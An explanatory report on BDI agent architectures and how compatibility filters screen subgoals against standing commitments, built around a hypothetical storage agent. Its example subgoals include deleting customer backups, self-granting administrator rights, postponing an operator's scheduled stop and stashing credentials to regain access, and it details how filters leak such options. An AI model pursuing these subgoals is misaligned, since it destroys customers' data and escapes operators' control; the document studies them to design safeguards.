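# Screening Instrumental Subgoals Against Standing Commitments in Agent Architectures

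## Plans, subgoals and standing commitments

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal. Most goals worth delegating take several steps, so an agent that plans keeps proposing smaller goals, or subgoals, to itself. For example, an agent asked to move an office's files to a new server may decide to free some disk space, and then to delete something to make room. The person who set the goal sees few of these subgoals in advance, and some of them would do harm. One possible safeguard is to check each new subgoal against the agent's existing commitments and drop it if it conflicts with them.

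This comparison comes from the belief-desire-intention (BDI) tradition and was not devised with safety in mind. The tradition grew up in the 1980s between philosophy and computer science, around the problem of how an agent with limited time can plan at all. A BDI architecture is an agent design with explicit stores of beliefs, desires and intentions. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) outlined an early one, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of human planning. Engineers adopted the model, and *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency* (Georgeff, Pell and colleagues) mentions a fault-diagnosis system for the space shuttle and factory process control among its applications.

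### Beliefs, desires and intentions

An agent's beliefs are what it takes to be true about the world, such as which files exist, who owns them and what the storage costs. In a program, a belief can be as simple as a variable's value or a database entry. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) points out that beliefs may be partial or inaccurate. The agent reasons from them anyway.

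Desires represent the states of affairs the agent would like to bring about. Michael Georgeff, who helped build early BDI systems, justified storing them by pointing out that ordinary software runs each subroutine with no record of its purpose, so it cannot recover by itself when a step fails. An agent that stores its desires can look for another way to achieve them, just as a traveller who misses a train can find another route because she remembers where she was going.

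An intention is a course of action or an end that the agent has settled on and treats as fixed in its further reasoning. Before the agent settles on it, it is an option, an action or subgoal proposed for consideration. Deliberation is the weighing of competing options, and it ends when the agent adopts one as an intention.

One reason to store intentions separately from desires and beliefs comes from *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984), which argues, against several earlier philosophers, that intending something is more than having the right desires and beliefs about it. Someone can reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing there isn't time for both, but intending both would be irrational. Intentions belong to plans, and a plan can't coordinate a day's activities unless the planner could carry out all of it. Bratman therefore requires intentions,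 but not desires, to be strongly consistent: it must be possible for all of them to succeed together in a world where the agent's beliefs are true. Basketball and the paper conflict only because of what the person believes about the hours left in the day, so someone who wrongly believed there was time for both would find no conflict.

The requirement covers what an agent intends, which is narrower than what it tries to do. Bratman imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and aiming at a target in each. The player knows the games are linked so that hitting both targets is impossible. Trying for both is still sensible because it raises the chance of hitting one. But intending to hit each target would violate strong consistency, so Bratman concludes that the player intends neither hit, although any hit will be intentional. An agent can therefore work towards an outcome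 that never appears among its intentions, which means that inspecting its intentions may not catch a bad outcome.

### What plans are for

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons why people form intentions in advance instead of making each decision when it comes up. First, deliberation takes time, and there may be little of it when the moment for action arrives. Second, people need to coordinate with one another and with their own later activities. For example, nobody can arrange to meet a traveller who has not decided when to arrive.

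Bratman's example is his own flight home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. Once he has decided to take it, he can stop asking whether to go, but he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. This is means-end reasoning, or working out which steps would achieve an end already adopted. An afternoon limousine would get him there, but he has already planned to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules it out. A cab or a bus after the meeting would fit, so he only needs to compare those two for speed, convenience and cost. If he decides on a cab at six, he will normally try to take one when he sees that it is six. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, still describes plans by these roles: they settle questions, pose problems of means, filter the candidate solutions and guide action.

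The meeting with the friend rules out the limousine before the comparison of options begins, rather than being weighed along with its price. Bratman calls such intentions "framework reasons". He distinguishes them from ordinary reasons because, if deciding to do something gave an ordinary reason to do it, a foolish decision could justify itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) records objections to this position, including the claim by Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny that there is no separate requirement of consistency, only reasons for and against each action. This dispute is about whether people who break the requirement are irrational, so a designer can build in a consistency check simply because it is useful.

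For any of this to work, intentions must persist for a while. Bratman treats leaving an intention in place as the default, so something has to prompt reconsideration, the reopening of a settled intention.

In the 1988 architecture, a compatibility filter drops options that conflict with existing intentions and beliefs, as in the example of the friend's afternoon. Bratman and colleagues state that its purpose is to reduce the computation that practical reasoning takes. The filter does not assess whether options are harmful. The limousine is not dangerous, and a burglar's plan for Saturday night would rule out a dinner invitation in the same way. Such a filter can prevent harm only if the agent already has commitments that the harmful options would violate, and only if it recognises the violation.

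Not every BDI agent screens options against its intentions. In her contribution to the panel that Georgeff and colleagues published, Martha Pollack separated the general idea of modelling agents with beliefs, desires and intentions from Bratman's particular claim that rational agents mostly bypass options that conflict with their intentions. She reserved the name IRMA, for Intelligent Resource-Bounded Machine Architecture, for models that include this claim. A designer can give an agent all three components and still have it weigh every option that comes up, so the label "BDI" is not evidence that a system screens options.

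### Commitments that outlast a task

Some intentions, such as a traveller's intention to fly home on Sunday, lapse once they are fulfilled, while others apply repeatedly. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) describes a diner who has adopted a policy of drinking one glass of wine with dinner because a second spoils the evening's work. Halfway through the meal, the diner values the second glass more highly on this occasion, but still prefers the one-glass pattern over the long run. Giving in would express what Bratman calls a singular commitment, which shapes reasoning and action on the spot. The policy is a general intention, whose role is to organise conduct over time.

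In this report, a standing commitment is an intention or rule meant to hold across tasks, such as never deleting the last backup. It is harder to uphold than an intention formed for one task. Someone who plans to meet a friend one afternoon rules out other uses of that time, and can usually foresee what they might be. A standing commitment has to cover options that arise in tasks nobody had thought of when the rule was written, so its wording matters a great deal. It also has to hold when an exception looks most attractive.

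Bratman gives policies only a presumption in their favour, which a present preference for a particular alternative will normally defeat. The one-glass policy survives because the diner expects to regret the second glass. An operator who wants customer data kept safe will want more than a presumption. The diner also chose the policy, whereas an artificial agent may receive its rules from the people who run it, and a sentence in its instructions does not necessarily work inside the agent as an intention does.

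### Instrumental subgoals

An instrumental subgoal is a goal that an agent pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. Most such subgoals are harmless. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of filing a tax return, which hardly anyone does for its own sake but which prevents trouble that would interfere with many other goals.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a few subgoals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, help with very many final goals. Bostrom named the thesis and inferred from it that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these subgoals. He built on work by Stephen Omohundro, whose 2008 list *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises as becoming more efficient, protecting one's goals from change, acquiring resources and avoiding being shut down. For example, an agent can do more for its goal if it keeps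 running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own existence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that such subgoals would be useful from the claim that agents will pursue them, and disputes the inference from the first to the second.

### The storage agent

Suppose that a company puts an agent in charge of its online storage. The bill runs to $10,000 a month, and the operator, the person responsible for the agent, tells it on Monday to bring the bill down to $7,000 by Friday. The agent has three standing commitments:

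- **C1:** keep a restorable backup of every customer file.
- **C2:** use only the permissions granted.
- **C3:** stop when the operator says so.

Looking for ways to save $3,000 a month, it thinks of six subgoals.

| Subgoal | Monthly saving | Use to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Delete duplicate logs | $1,200 | Part of the cut |
| (b) Compress old files | $1,900 | Part of the cut |
| (c) Delete customer backups | $3,500 | The whole cut in one step |
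| (d) Grant itself administrator rights | None directly | Access to files and settings it cannot now change |
| (e) Postpone a stop that the operator has scheduled before Friday | None directly | More time to finish |
| (f) Keep a copy of its credentials on a second server | None directly | A way back in if it loses access |

Subgoals (a) and (b) together save $3,100, which exceeds the target by only $100 and harms nobody. Neither is enough alone. If a check wrongly rejected compressing old files, the agent would have only $1,200 of harmless savings and a strong financial reason to delete the backups. Even if the check rejected nothing, an agent that considered only the bill would rank (c) first, because it meets the target alone with $500 to spare.

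Deleting backups is a shortcut specific to this task, useful to an agent that pays for storage but not to one that books flights. Wider permissions, being stopped later and a spare set of credentials could help either agent, so they are the kind of subgoal the convergence thesis describes. The agent in the example has a target and a deadline, and each of the six subgoals would make the target easier to reach or failure less likely. The example doesn't assume that the agent is malicious or values power.

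The commitments also differ in form. C1 is a maintenance goal, which means the agent must keep a condition true rather than bring one about, and the agent could breach it through many actions whose descriptions don't mention backups. C2 limits the means the agent may use for any goal. C3 applies only once the operator gives an instruction, which leaves some room for argument about a stop that is scheduled but has not yet happened.

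If the filter is meant to save effort, it does well here when it uses little computation to spare the agent from weighing options that its plans already exclude, and an occasional mistake may be acceptable for the sake of speed. If it is meant to protect the company's customers, it has to keep the harmful subgoals from being carried out while leaving (a) and (b) available, and even one mistake about the backups could be unacceptable. Which of the six subgoals does a check against C1 to C3 remove, and how dependably?

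## How the compatibility filter decides which options are considered

In IRMA, the architecture that Bratman and colleagues outlined in 1988, an agent has beliefs, desires, intentions and a plan library. The library holds recipes that record which actions the agent believes would produce which effects in which conditions. A recipe for emptying a storage server can stay in the library for years without the agent ever planning to empty one. Bratman and colleagues use the word "plan" only for what the agent has adopted, and the filter compares new options only with beliefs and adopted plans.

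### From proposal to intention

Two components propose options. The means-end reasoner looks for ways to complete plans that the agent has adopted but not finished. If the agent intends to read a certain book today, the reasoner may propose borrowing it from the library or buying it. It can run at any time, but it must run once a plan is in danger of failing because the agent has not decided on the means. The opportunity analyser responds to changes the agent notices in its surroundings, which may offer an unexpected way to satisfy a desire or avoid a threat. In the storage example, the means-end reasoner would propose most of the six subgoals, since they are ways of cutting the bill. The opportunity analyser might propose postponing the stop when the agent notices the stop on the operator's schedule.

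Every option from either component goes to the compatibility filter, and those that pass go on to deliberation. Whatever the agent adopts there joins its plans, and the filter tests later options against those plans. The order of decisions therefore matters. A cab and a bus to the airport can both pass the filter, but once a traveller has settled on a cab at six, a bus at six is no longer compatible.

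The filter override runs in parallel with the compatibility filter and specifies conditions under which the agent should reconsider. It has no effect on options that pass the filter. If an option fails but meets one of the conditions, the agent deliberates about it alongside the intention it conflicts with. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, stresses that an override only puts the option back under consideration. Someone who has booked a trip to New York to see a Broadway musical may reconsider when a favourite artist announces a concert at home, and still decide to go on the trip.

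How sensitive the override should be depends on when intentions ought to be reopened. The 1988 design exempts no intention from the override, whatever its setting. If a designer set it to respond to unusually large savings, the $3,500 saved by deleting customer backups would trigger it, and the storage agent would then weigh keeping the backups against reducing the bill.

Bratman and colleagues leave open how the agent weighs the options that reach deliberation. Cariani assumes some calculation of expected value, in which the agent multiplies the value of each possible result by its likelihood and adds the products. Existing plans can also affect this weighing. *Evaluating new options in the context of existing plans* (Horty and Pollack, 2001) contrasts its approach with the standard theory of rational choice, which evaluates each option in isolation. Compressing old files alone would leave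 the storage agent $1,100 short of its target, but the same compression meets the target once the agent has decided to delete the duplicate logs.

### The consistency test

The filter applies Bratman's requirement of strong consistency, and an option fails if adding it to the agent's plans would break that requirement. Bratman and colleagues state the requirement only roughly, but it can be written out. If P stands for the agent's plans, B for its beliefs and *o* for a new option, then:

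An option *o* is compatible with P and B if and only if, in at least one possible world, everything in B is true and the agent carries out both *o* and everything in P.

In Bratman's example, taking the airport limousine fails this test only because the traveller believes it leaves in the afternoon, when he is due to meet his friend, and that he can't be in two places at once. If he believed the limousine left in the evening, the option would pass, even if he were wrong.

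Bratman distinguishes an option's relevance from its admissibility. The limousine is relevant to the plan to fly home, but inadmissible. Similarly, the storage agent's target makes every way of saving money relevant, including deleting the backups, so any reason for excluding the deletion has to come from the agent's other plans or beliefs.

### Partial plans

A plan usually leaves many details open. The agent can't foresee how the world will change, so settling them far in advance is often wasted effort. Bratman and colleagues describe someone who plans to lecture until noon, buy a book on the way back, attend a meeting and later collect her child from school. The plan has a gap in time, because she hasn't decided what to do between the meeting and leaving for the school. It also leaves some of the means open, because she hasn't chosen a route to the shop or a credit card to pay with.

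What she leaves open affects which options pass the filter. Suppose she has $40 in cash, the book costs $25, and she is considering a lunch that would take all $40. The lunch conflicts with her plan if she has already decided to pay for the book in cash, but not if she has decided only to buy the book, because she can still pay by card. Under the test above, an option is compatible with a partial plan if at least one way of completing the plan leaves room for the option. If she believes that the shop takes only cash, no way of completing the plan leaves room for the lunch, so it fails even though she never decided how to pay.

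A partial plan tends to exclude fewer options than a detailed one. An agent that settles the details early has less to deliberate about later but is less able to adapt.

Options can be partial too, which matters if the filter is meant to prevent harm. Suppose the storage agent proposes to "reorganise the backup archive". This is compatible with C1, the commitment to keep a restorable backup of every customer file, because the agent could reorganise the archive without losing anything. If the agent then proposes deleting the old archive as a step, the filter tests that step separately and can still reject it. But the filter tests only the steps that the agent proposes as options, so it never examines the deletion if the agent instead runs a recipe from its library that includes it.

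### Why the filter has to be cheap

Bratman and colleagues introduced filtering to save computation, so they require it to take much less computation than deliberation. Cariani points out that if filtering took as much computation as deliberation, the agent could deliberate about every available option instead.

A rough calculation shows how cheap the filter must be. Suppose an agent has *n* options, checking one costs *c*, weighing one costs *d*, and a fraction *s* of the options pass. Weighing everything costs *nd*, while filtering first costs *nc* + *snd*. Filtering is cheaper only if

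*c* < (1 − *s*)*d*.

If four of the storage agent's six subgoals pass, the filter saves effort only if checking an option takes less than a third of the effort of weighing it. This calculation ignores the override and assumes that the effort of deliberation grows in proportion to the number of options. If weighing options is very easy, a separate filter may be pointless. Cariani accepts this but doubts that planning is generally so easy, giving the example of choosing when to change the subject of a conversation.

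The compatibility check needs to take less effort than the deliberation it replaces only when its purpose is to save effort. A company that wants to protect its customers' backups might reasonably run a check that takes more effort than the deliberation would.

A complete consistency check can take a lot of computation, so Bratman and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the computation. One is to look only for certain kinds of conflict, such as overlaps in time and place. For an important class of cases, an algorithm can find these in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This is enough to rule out the limousine, but it would miss the conflict over cash because lunch and the bookshop visit take place at different times.

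Checking for overlaps in the agent's timetable would also be a poor way to enforce C1, because C1 isn't an appointment. If the designer leaves C1 out of the timetable, deleting the backups overlaps with nothing and passes. If she enters C1 for every hour, every action overlaps with it, including compressing old files. She would then have to specify which overlaps matter, which requires knowing which actions endanger the backups.

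The other suggestion is to accept an imperfect filter based on defeasible reasoning, in which the agent draws provisional conclusions that further information could overturn. A leaky filter lets some incompatible options through, and a clogged filter blocks some compatible ones. Bratman and colleagues consider such filters still useful, which is reasonable for their purpose. A leak typically leads to some unnecessary deliberation, while a clog may make the agent miss a good opportunity.

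The same errors can be much more serious for the storage agent. If the filter lets the deletion of backups through, the agent may adopt that option because it saves so much. Bratman and colleagues describe no second consistency check between deliberation and adoption, so no later step is certain to catch the mistake. If the filter wrongly blocks compression, no customer loses data, but the agent can no longer reach its target harmlessly.

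### The storage agent's first pass

Suppose the filter finds every conflict that follows from the agent's plans and beliefs, so that errors in computing the test are not confused with the limits of the test itself. Suppose also that the agent holds C1 to C3 as intentions, along with its intention to cut the bill. It believes that the backups in (c) are the only restorable copies and that nobody has given it permission to change access rights.

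| Subgoal | Comparison with the commitments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Delete duplicate logs | Every customer file keeps its backup, and the agent has permission to delete logs | Passes |
| (b) Compress old files | The files and their backups remain restorable | Passes |
| (c) Delete customer backups | No restorable backup would remain, contrary to C1 | Fails |
| (d) Grant itself administrator rights | The agent would be using a permission it was never given, contrary to C2 | Fails |
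| (e) Postpone the scheduled stop | This conflicts with C3 if the agent counts the scheduled stop as an instruction | Depends on the agent's beliefs |
| (f) Keep a copy of its credentials on a second server | None of the three commitments covers this | Passes |

The filter drops (c) because of what the agent believes about the other copies. If the agent believed that a second complete set of backups existed elsewhere, deleting the first set would be compatible with C1. This would be the right result if the second set existed, but if the belief were false, the filter would let the agent delete the only complete set.

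Option (e), postponing the stop, is harder to judge. C3 requires the agent to stop when the operator says so. If the agent believes that the scheduled stop is already an instruction to stop at that time, postponing it means disobeying, and (e) fails. But if the agent treats the schedule as just another server setting and applies C3 only to instructions that arrive while it is working, (e) passes, because there is a possible world in which the agent moves the stop to Saturday, receives no further instruction and keeps all three commitments. The operator would call this a leak, but the filter applied the test correctly to the beliefs it was given, and the mistake is in how the agent represents the schedule.

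Suppose the agent has permission to read its own credentials and to write to the second server. It can then make the copy in (f) and still keep every customer file backed up, use only the permissions it has, and stop when told to. Because (f) is compatible with everything the agent intends, even a perfectly accurate filter would let it through.

The compatibility filter checks whether an option conflicts with the agent's plans, not whether it would cause harm. If the agent had already planned to leave the old files uncompressed until Friday for an audit, the filter would drop (b), even though compressing them might harm nobody. Copying the credentials passes the filter, even though the agent could use the copy to get back in after the operator has withdrawn its access.

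An option that passes the filter must still survive deliberation before the agent adopts it. But (f) costs almost nothing and doesn't compete with the other ways of saving money, so an agent that cares only about the bill and the deadline has no reason to reject it.

### Adding more commitments

A designer who notices this can add another commitment, C4: keep no copy of your credentials on any other server. The filter would then drop (f) the same way it drops (c). *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) develops a version of this approach for planning programs. In one of its examples, which closely resembles the storage agent, an operator tells a software robot to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and the robot does so by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up.

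Weld and Etzioni propose a type of constraint called "dont-disturb". The designer specifies a condition, and wherever that condition holds at the start, it must still hold after every action in the plan. To protect files, the condition could be that a file either exists or has a copy on tape. Before adding an action to its plan, the agent compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. Deleting a file that has no copy on tape would violate the file constraint, so the agent must either reject the deletion or archive the file first. If the agent is ordered to free disk space and can do so only by deleting valuable files, it refuses.

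Weld and Etzioni's program differs from the 1988 filter in two ways. First, it can repair an option instead of dropping it. For example, the storage agent might copy the backups to cheaper storage before deleting the originals. Second, it has no override for weighing a "dont-disturb" constraint against its goal. For less serious matters, Weld and Etzioni provide a weaker constraint, "restore", under which the agent undoes its changes unless doing so would defeat the goal.

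A "dont-disturb" constraint demands less than C1 because it forbids only new violations. If a customer file has no backup on Monday, the agent doesn't have to create one. These constraints can never contradict one another, however many the designer adds, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. But each addition may also exclude something harmless. A constraint against changing customers' files in any way would help protect their data, but it could also rule out compression and leave the agent $1,800 short of its target.

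Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting situation, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has predictable effects. They also require each action's description to list every change it makes to the conditions the agent reasons about. Suppose the company encrypts its backups and the storage agent considers deleting some old encryption keys. If the action's description mentions the keys but not that the backups become unreadable without them, the check finds no conflict with C1. Postponing the stop can pass the check for a similar reason, if its description mentions the schedule change but not that the agent will keep running after the operator wanted it to stop.

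Even with perfect descriptions, someone has to think of the harm in advance. C4 covers copies of credentials, but the agent could instead regain access by opening a second account or setting up a job that restores its access later. A general rule against causing harm would cover all of these, but only if the agent could recognise harm. Weld and Etzioni leave open whether constraints like theirs are the right way to represent harm.

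## Computing whether a new subgoal conflicts with existing plans

The discussion so far has assumed that the storage agent's filter finds every conflict that follows from its plans and beliefs. A real program has to compute those conflicts, and quick computations find only some kinds.

### Overlaps in time

Clashes of time are the easiest conflicts to compute. Bratman and colleagues suggested finding them by constraint propagation, in which a program combines the limits it knows to derive tighter ones, until it reaches a contradiction or has nothing left to derive. Suppose that compressing the old files takes three hours, can't start until the office closes at 20:00, and must finish before the nightly backup starts at 22:00. If *s* is the starting hour and *e* the finishing hour, then

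*s* ≥ 20, *e* ≥ *s* + 3, *e* ≤ 22.

The first two constraints imply that *e* is at least 23, which contradicts the third, so the compression doesn't fit. Each constraint here limits either a single time or the difference between two times, which makes this a Simple Temporal Problem. A program can check constraints on *n* times for a contradiction in a number of steps that grows with *n*³.

The task gets harder when a constraint contains an "or". The compression could run before or after the backup, as long as the two jobs don't overlap. Each such pair of jobs has two possible orders, so ten pairs give up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. *Agents for Dynamic Plan Management* (Pollack, 2001) reports algorithms that solved such problems about a hundred times faster than the best earlier ones. The new algorithms also work out what extra constraints an option needs in order to fit, so the program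 could accept the compression on condition that it starts after the backup ends.

But an action can break a commitment without overlapping with anything, as deleting the backups would. To catch such conflicts, the agent has to compare the effects of its actions.

### Goal-plan trees

Many BDI programs choose plans from a library instead of building them from scratch. A plan may contain subgoals, each with its own list of plans, which together form a goal-plan tree. To complete a plan, the agent must achieve all its subgoals, but to achieve a goal it needs only one of the plans listed under it.

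In 2003 John Thangarajah, Lin Padgham and Michael Winikoff used these trees to detect interference between an agent's goals. According to Shaw and Bordini's *Towards Alternative Approaches to Reasoning About Goals*, the method gives every plan and goal in the tree a summary of its requirements and effects, which the program collects from the bottom of the tree upwards. An effect is definite if every way of achieving the goal produces it, and potential if only some ways do. The agent can therefore inspect a goal's consequences before adopting it. This helps with the problem, noted earlier, that a filter which tests only proposed steps never examines a deletion inside a recipe.

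In *Reasoning about the Executability of Goal-Plan Trees*, Yao, de Silva and Logan give exact rules for computing the definite and potential effects of goals and plans. A goal's definite effects are the definite effects shared by all its plans. Its potential effects are all the other effects, definite or potential, of any of its plans. A definite effect of one step in a plan remains definite for the whole plan only if no later step could undo it.

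Suppose the storage agent considers the goal of renting less storage, and its library contains this tree:

- **Goal:** rent less storage
  - **Only plan:** empty some disks, then return them
    - **Subgoal:** empty some disks
      - **Plan A:** compress old files
      - **Plan B:** delete customer backups
    - **Action:** return the empty disks

Working upwards from the bottom gives these summaries:

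| Part of the tree | Definite effects | Potential effects |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: compress old files | Disks emptied, files compressed | None |
| Plan B: delete customer backups | Disks emptied, backups gone | None |
| Subgoal: empty some disks | Disks emptied | Files compressed, backups gone |
| Action: return the empty disks | Disks returned | None |
| Goal: rent less storage | Disks emptied, disks returned | Files compressed, backups gone |

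Plan B definitely causes the loss of the backups, but plan A avoids it, so the loss is only potential for the subgoal and for the top-level goal. The summary contains no estimate of how likely the loss is. The filter has to decide whether a potential violation of C1, the backup commitment, is enough to reject the goal.

If the goal is rejected, the agent loses not only the deletion but also the compression, which would have saved $1,900. The filter is clogged, since the agent could have rented less storage and kept every backup. If the filter rejects only definite violations, the goal passes and the filter leaks, because nothing then stops the agent from choosing plan B, which saves $1,600 a month more than plan A.

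A filter that looks only for definite violations can even accept a goal that the agent has no permissible way to achieve. Suppose that compression is impossible and that the agent can only delete the backups or grant itself administrator rights and move files onto another department's disks. The first plan breaks C1, and the second breaks C2, the permissions commitment. Neither violation occurs in both plans, so each counts as only a potential violation for the goal, and the filter accepts it.

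A designer can avoid much of this dilemma by letting the goal through and testing again when the agent chooses between plans. In the original tree, plan A would then pass and plan B would fail. But the agent might get partway through a task and find no permissible plan left. If the compression fails because some files are locked, for example, many BDI languages make the agent try the next plan on the list. Winikoff's *An Integrated Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions* therefore calculates a goal's worst case as though the agent had to execute every plan for that goal. With a second test, the storage agent would stop when compression failed, leaving the bill too high but the customers' backups intact.

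### Protecting a condition while it is needed

Thangarajah and colleagues designed their method mainly for conflicts that good timing can resolve. In their standard example, a Mars rover drives to a location to test the soil, and another goal requires it to be somewhere else. The agent protects the rover's location from when it arrives until the test is finished, and delays the other goal until then.

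The backups covered by C1 are always needed, so a goal that has to wait until the agent may delete them will wait forever. Postponing a goal that conflicts with a standing commitment therefore amounts to rejecting it.

Whether a check finds a conflict also depends on which of a plan's effects it counts. Yao and colleagues point out that Thangarajah and colleagues include effects that occur at any stage of a plan, whereas earlier work by Bradley Clement and Edmund Durfee includes only those that hold at the end. A plan that deletes the backups in the morning and makes new ones at night is harmless if only its final effects count, but a disk failure that afternoon could destroy customers' files permanently. A check on C1 therefore has to include intermediate effects.

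### How hard the calculation is

Shaw and Bordini warn that summary information can grow exponentially with the number of goals and plans, while Winikoff considers it easy to compute unless plans are recursive, meaning that a plan can lead back to itself. Both can be right, depending on how much detail the summary includes. A simple list of effects can't be longer than the list of conditions the agent tracks, but it omits which effects occur together.

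That omission can matter for backups. Suppose the company has two complete sets and C1 requires only one. If a single subgoal has two alternative plans, one that deletes the first set and one that deletes the second, the agent will delete at most one set. If the two plans belong to separate subgoals, the agent could delete both sets and violate C1. The simple list shows only that each set might be lost, so it is the same in both cases. To distinguish them, the program must track combinations of choices, and ten independent choices between two plans give 1,024 combinations.

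Finding a schedule for a whole set of goals is hard too. *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem* (Shaw, Farwer and Bordini, 2008) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether an agent can choose and order its plans so that it achieves every top-level goal, meets every plan's conditions and never runs out of resources. A program can check a proposed schedule in polynomial time, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds a valid schedule when one exists.

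Their proof translates a standard logic problem, 3SAT, into goals and plans. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula such as

(*a* or *b* or *c*) and (not-*a* or not-*b* or *c*)

true. Each bracket becomes a subgoal, and each of its three entries becomes a plan for achieving it. The plans for *a* and not-*a* need the same resource, and only one unit of it exists, so the agent can't use both. The two brackets containing *c* can share a single plan. A workable schedule then exists exactly when the formula can be true, so a fast method for scheduling would also be a fast method for 3SAT.

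This result is a greater obstacle to saving effort than to preventing harm. An agent may have to search for a schedule to find out whether it can fit in one more goal. To protect the backups, it only needs to check the schedule it is about to follow. That check is easy, but only once the agent has chosen its plans and their order, and BDI agents usually leave much of that open.

### Petri nets

Shaw and Bordini tried to avoid summaries by translating goals and plans into a Petri net, a model in which tokens move between places through transitions. A transition can occur only if the places leading into it hold enough tokens. When one plan produces an effect that a later plan needs, the net marks the effect as protected. Any plan that would change the effect must wait until the later plan has finished with it.

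In a test of this protection, a simulated agent had 20 goals, each of which had to set certain variables and read them later. A goal failed if another goal changed one of its variables before it had read them. In all 50 runs of each setting, the agent with the protection achieved all its goals. Without it, the agent achieved about 21 per cent of its goals when they shared five variables and needed them for long periods, and about 46 per cent when they shared ten for periods of random length.

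The translation has drawbacks. Shaw and Bordini built their nets by hand, although they designed them in modules so that a program could eventually build them. Winikoff objects that the translation makes it hard to extend the reasoning, verify it, or trace a result back to the agent's goals and plans.

Summaries also proved necessary once resources were involved. Shaw and colleagues added a check that totals the resources needed by a new goal and by the goals an agent has already adopted, and lets the agent start the new goal only if there is enough for all of them. They tested it with 30 goals and five kinds of consumable resource. An agent without the check started all 30 goals and wasted resources on many it couldn't finish. The agent with the check finished every goal it started and, when resources were low or moderate, achieved 36 to 96 per cent more goals in about the same time.

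These gains in the number of tasks completed are large and took little computation, but neither experiment included a rule that the agent had to keep even if that meant failing at its goals. The simulations also contained no hidden effects, since goals interfered with each other only through variables and resources that the net represented.

### Interleaving individual steps

An agent can avoid some conflicts only by switching between plans partway through. Yao and Logan (2016), in *Action-Level Intention Selection for BDI Agents*, describe a rover that must collect and analyse a rock sample and also compress and transmit an image. Analysing the rock overwrites the image, and transmitting the image turns the rover away from the rock, so completing either plan first ruins the other. The rover can complete both only by collecting the sample and compressing the image before it analyses or transmits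 anything.

Yao and Logan's scheduler uses simulation to search for such orders. Before each action, it builds a tree of possible next steps, plays out many continuations at random, and counts how many goals each one achieves. It then takes the step that led to the best result. Yao and Logan compared it with three other methods on sets of ten goals in an environment that changed only through the agent's own actions.

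| Method | Goals achieved when every subgoal had two plans | Goals achieved when 75% of subgoals had only one plan |
|---|---|---|
| Finish one goal before starting the next | 10 | 7.36 |
| Take one step of each goal in turn | 2.82 | 2.12 |
| Summary information | 9.72 | 8.52 |
| Simulation of individual steps | 10 | 10 |

The simulation method still achieved an average of 9.08 goals with two plans per subgoal when almost two conditions per step also changed for reasons outside the agent's control.

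The scheduler is built to achieve as many goals as possible and by default treats them as equally important. If a designer entered C1 as another goal, a schedule that achieved two extra goals by deleting the backups would rank above one that kept the backups. To make C1 binding, the designer would have to exclude from the search any action that violates it.

The same issue arises when no schedule can satisfy all the agent's intentions. In *Revising Conflicting Intention Sets in BDI Agents*, Shapiro, Sardina and colleagues (2012) set out which intentions an agent should drop or modify. In their example, an agent with $1,700 intends to buy a printer for up to $500 and a laptop that could take the whole budget. Dropping either purchase would resolve the conflict, but they prefer that the agent keep both goals by choosing a different laptop that costs at most $1,000. Their criteria favour intentions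 that succeed in more circumstances, preserve more goals and require smaller changes. None of these criteria protects a particular intention from being dropped, so an agent that stored C1 as an ordinary intention might drop it to resolve a conflict with the savings target.

### What an option costs given existing plans

Existing plans can also change what a compatible option costs, and Horty and Pollack's method puts a figure on the change. If K(P) is the lowest cost of carrying out the existing plans P, and K(P + *o*) is the lowest cost of carrying them out together with option *o*, the cost of the option in context is

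K(P + *o*) − K(P).

Pollack's example is an agent that has to get to the airport tomorrow afternoon and hasn't decided between a taxi and a shuttle van. Suppose the taxi costs $50, the van costs $20, and someone proposes a lunchtime meeting worth $25 to the agent. If the meeting is at the agent's office and likely to run late, attending it rules out the van. The cheapest way to the airport rises from $20 to $50, so the meeting costs the agent $30, which is more than it's worth, even though it would have cost nothing on a day without a flight.

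If the meeting is at an airport hotel instead, the result is reversed. On another day, the agent would have to pay $40 for a return trip by van to attend a meeting worth $25. Tomorrow it is already going to the airport, so the two plans share the journey and the meeting adds no cost.

Calculating these costs exactly can require comparing many ways of completing and combining the plans. Pollack therefore describes an anytime algorithm, which can return an estimate whenever the agent needs one and improves it given more time.

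Shared steps can also make a harmful option cheaper. Suppose the storage agent values a spare copy of its credentials at $10, and opening a secure connection to the second server costs $30 of computing time. Making the copy isn't worthwhile on its own, but if the agent already plans to open the connection to move some logs, copying the credentials costs almost nothing extra and becomes attractive. The calculation includes the risk to the company only if someone has entered it as a cost.

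### Effects that nobody wrote down

All these methods depend on what someone has recorded about each action. Interval checking needs times, while goal-plan trees and Petri nets need conditions and effects. Yao and Logan acknowledge that their scheduler requires developers to write these down for every action. Like Weld and Etzioni's check, all these methods would miss the danger in deleting the encryption keys if the action's description didn't mention the backups.

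Garland and Lesh (2002), in *Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions*, note that most planning systems assume an action has no effects beyond those listed. They consider complete descriptions exceedingly difficult and time-consuming to write, so they propose that experts also record what they know an action does *not* do. Their program works backwards through a plan, tracking the conditions that later steps or the final goal still need. It lists a risk wherever an earlier action might destroy one of those conditions, unless an expert has ruled that out. Its running time grows only with the length of the plan multiplied by the number of conditions.

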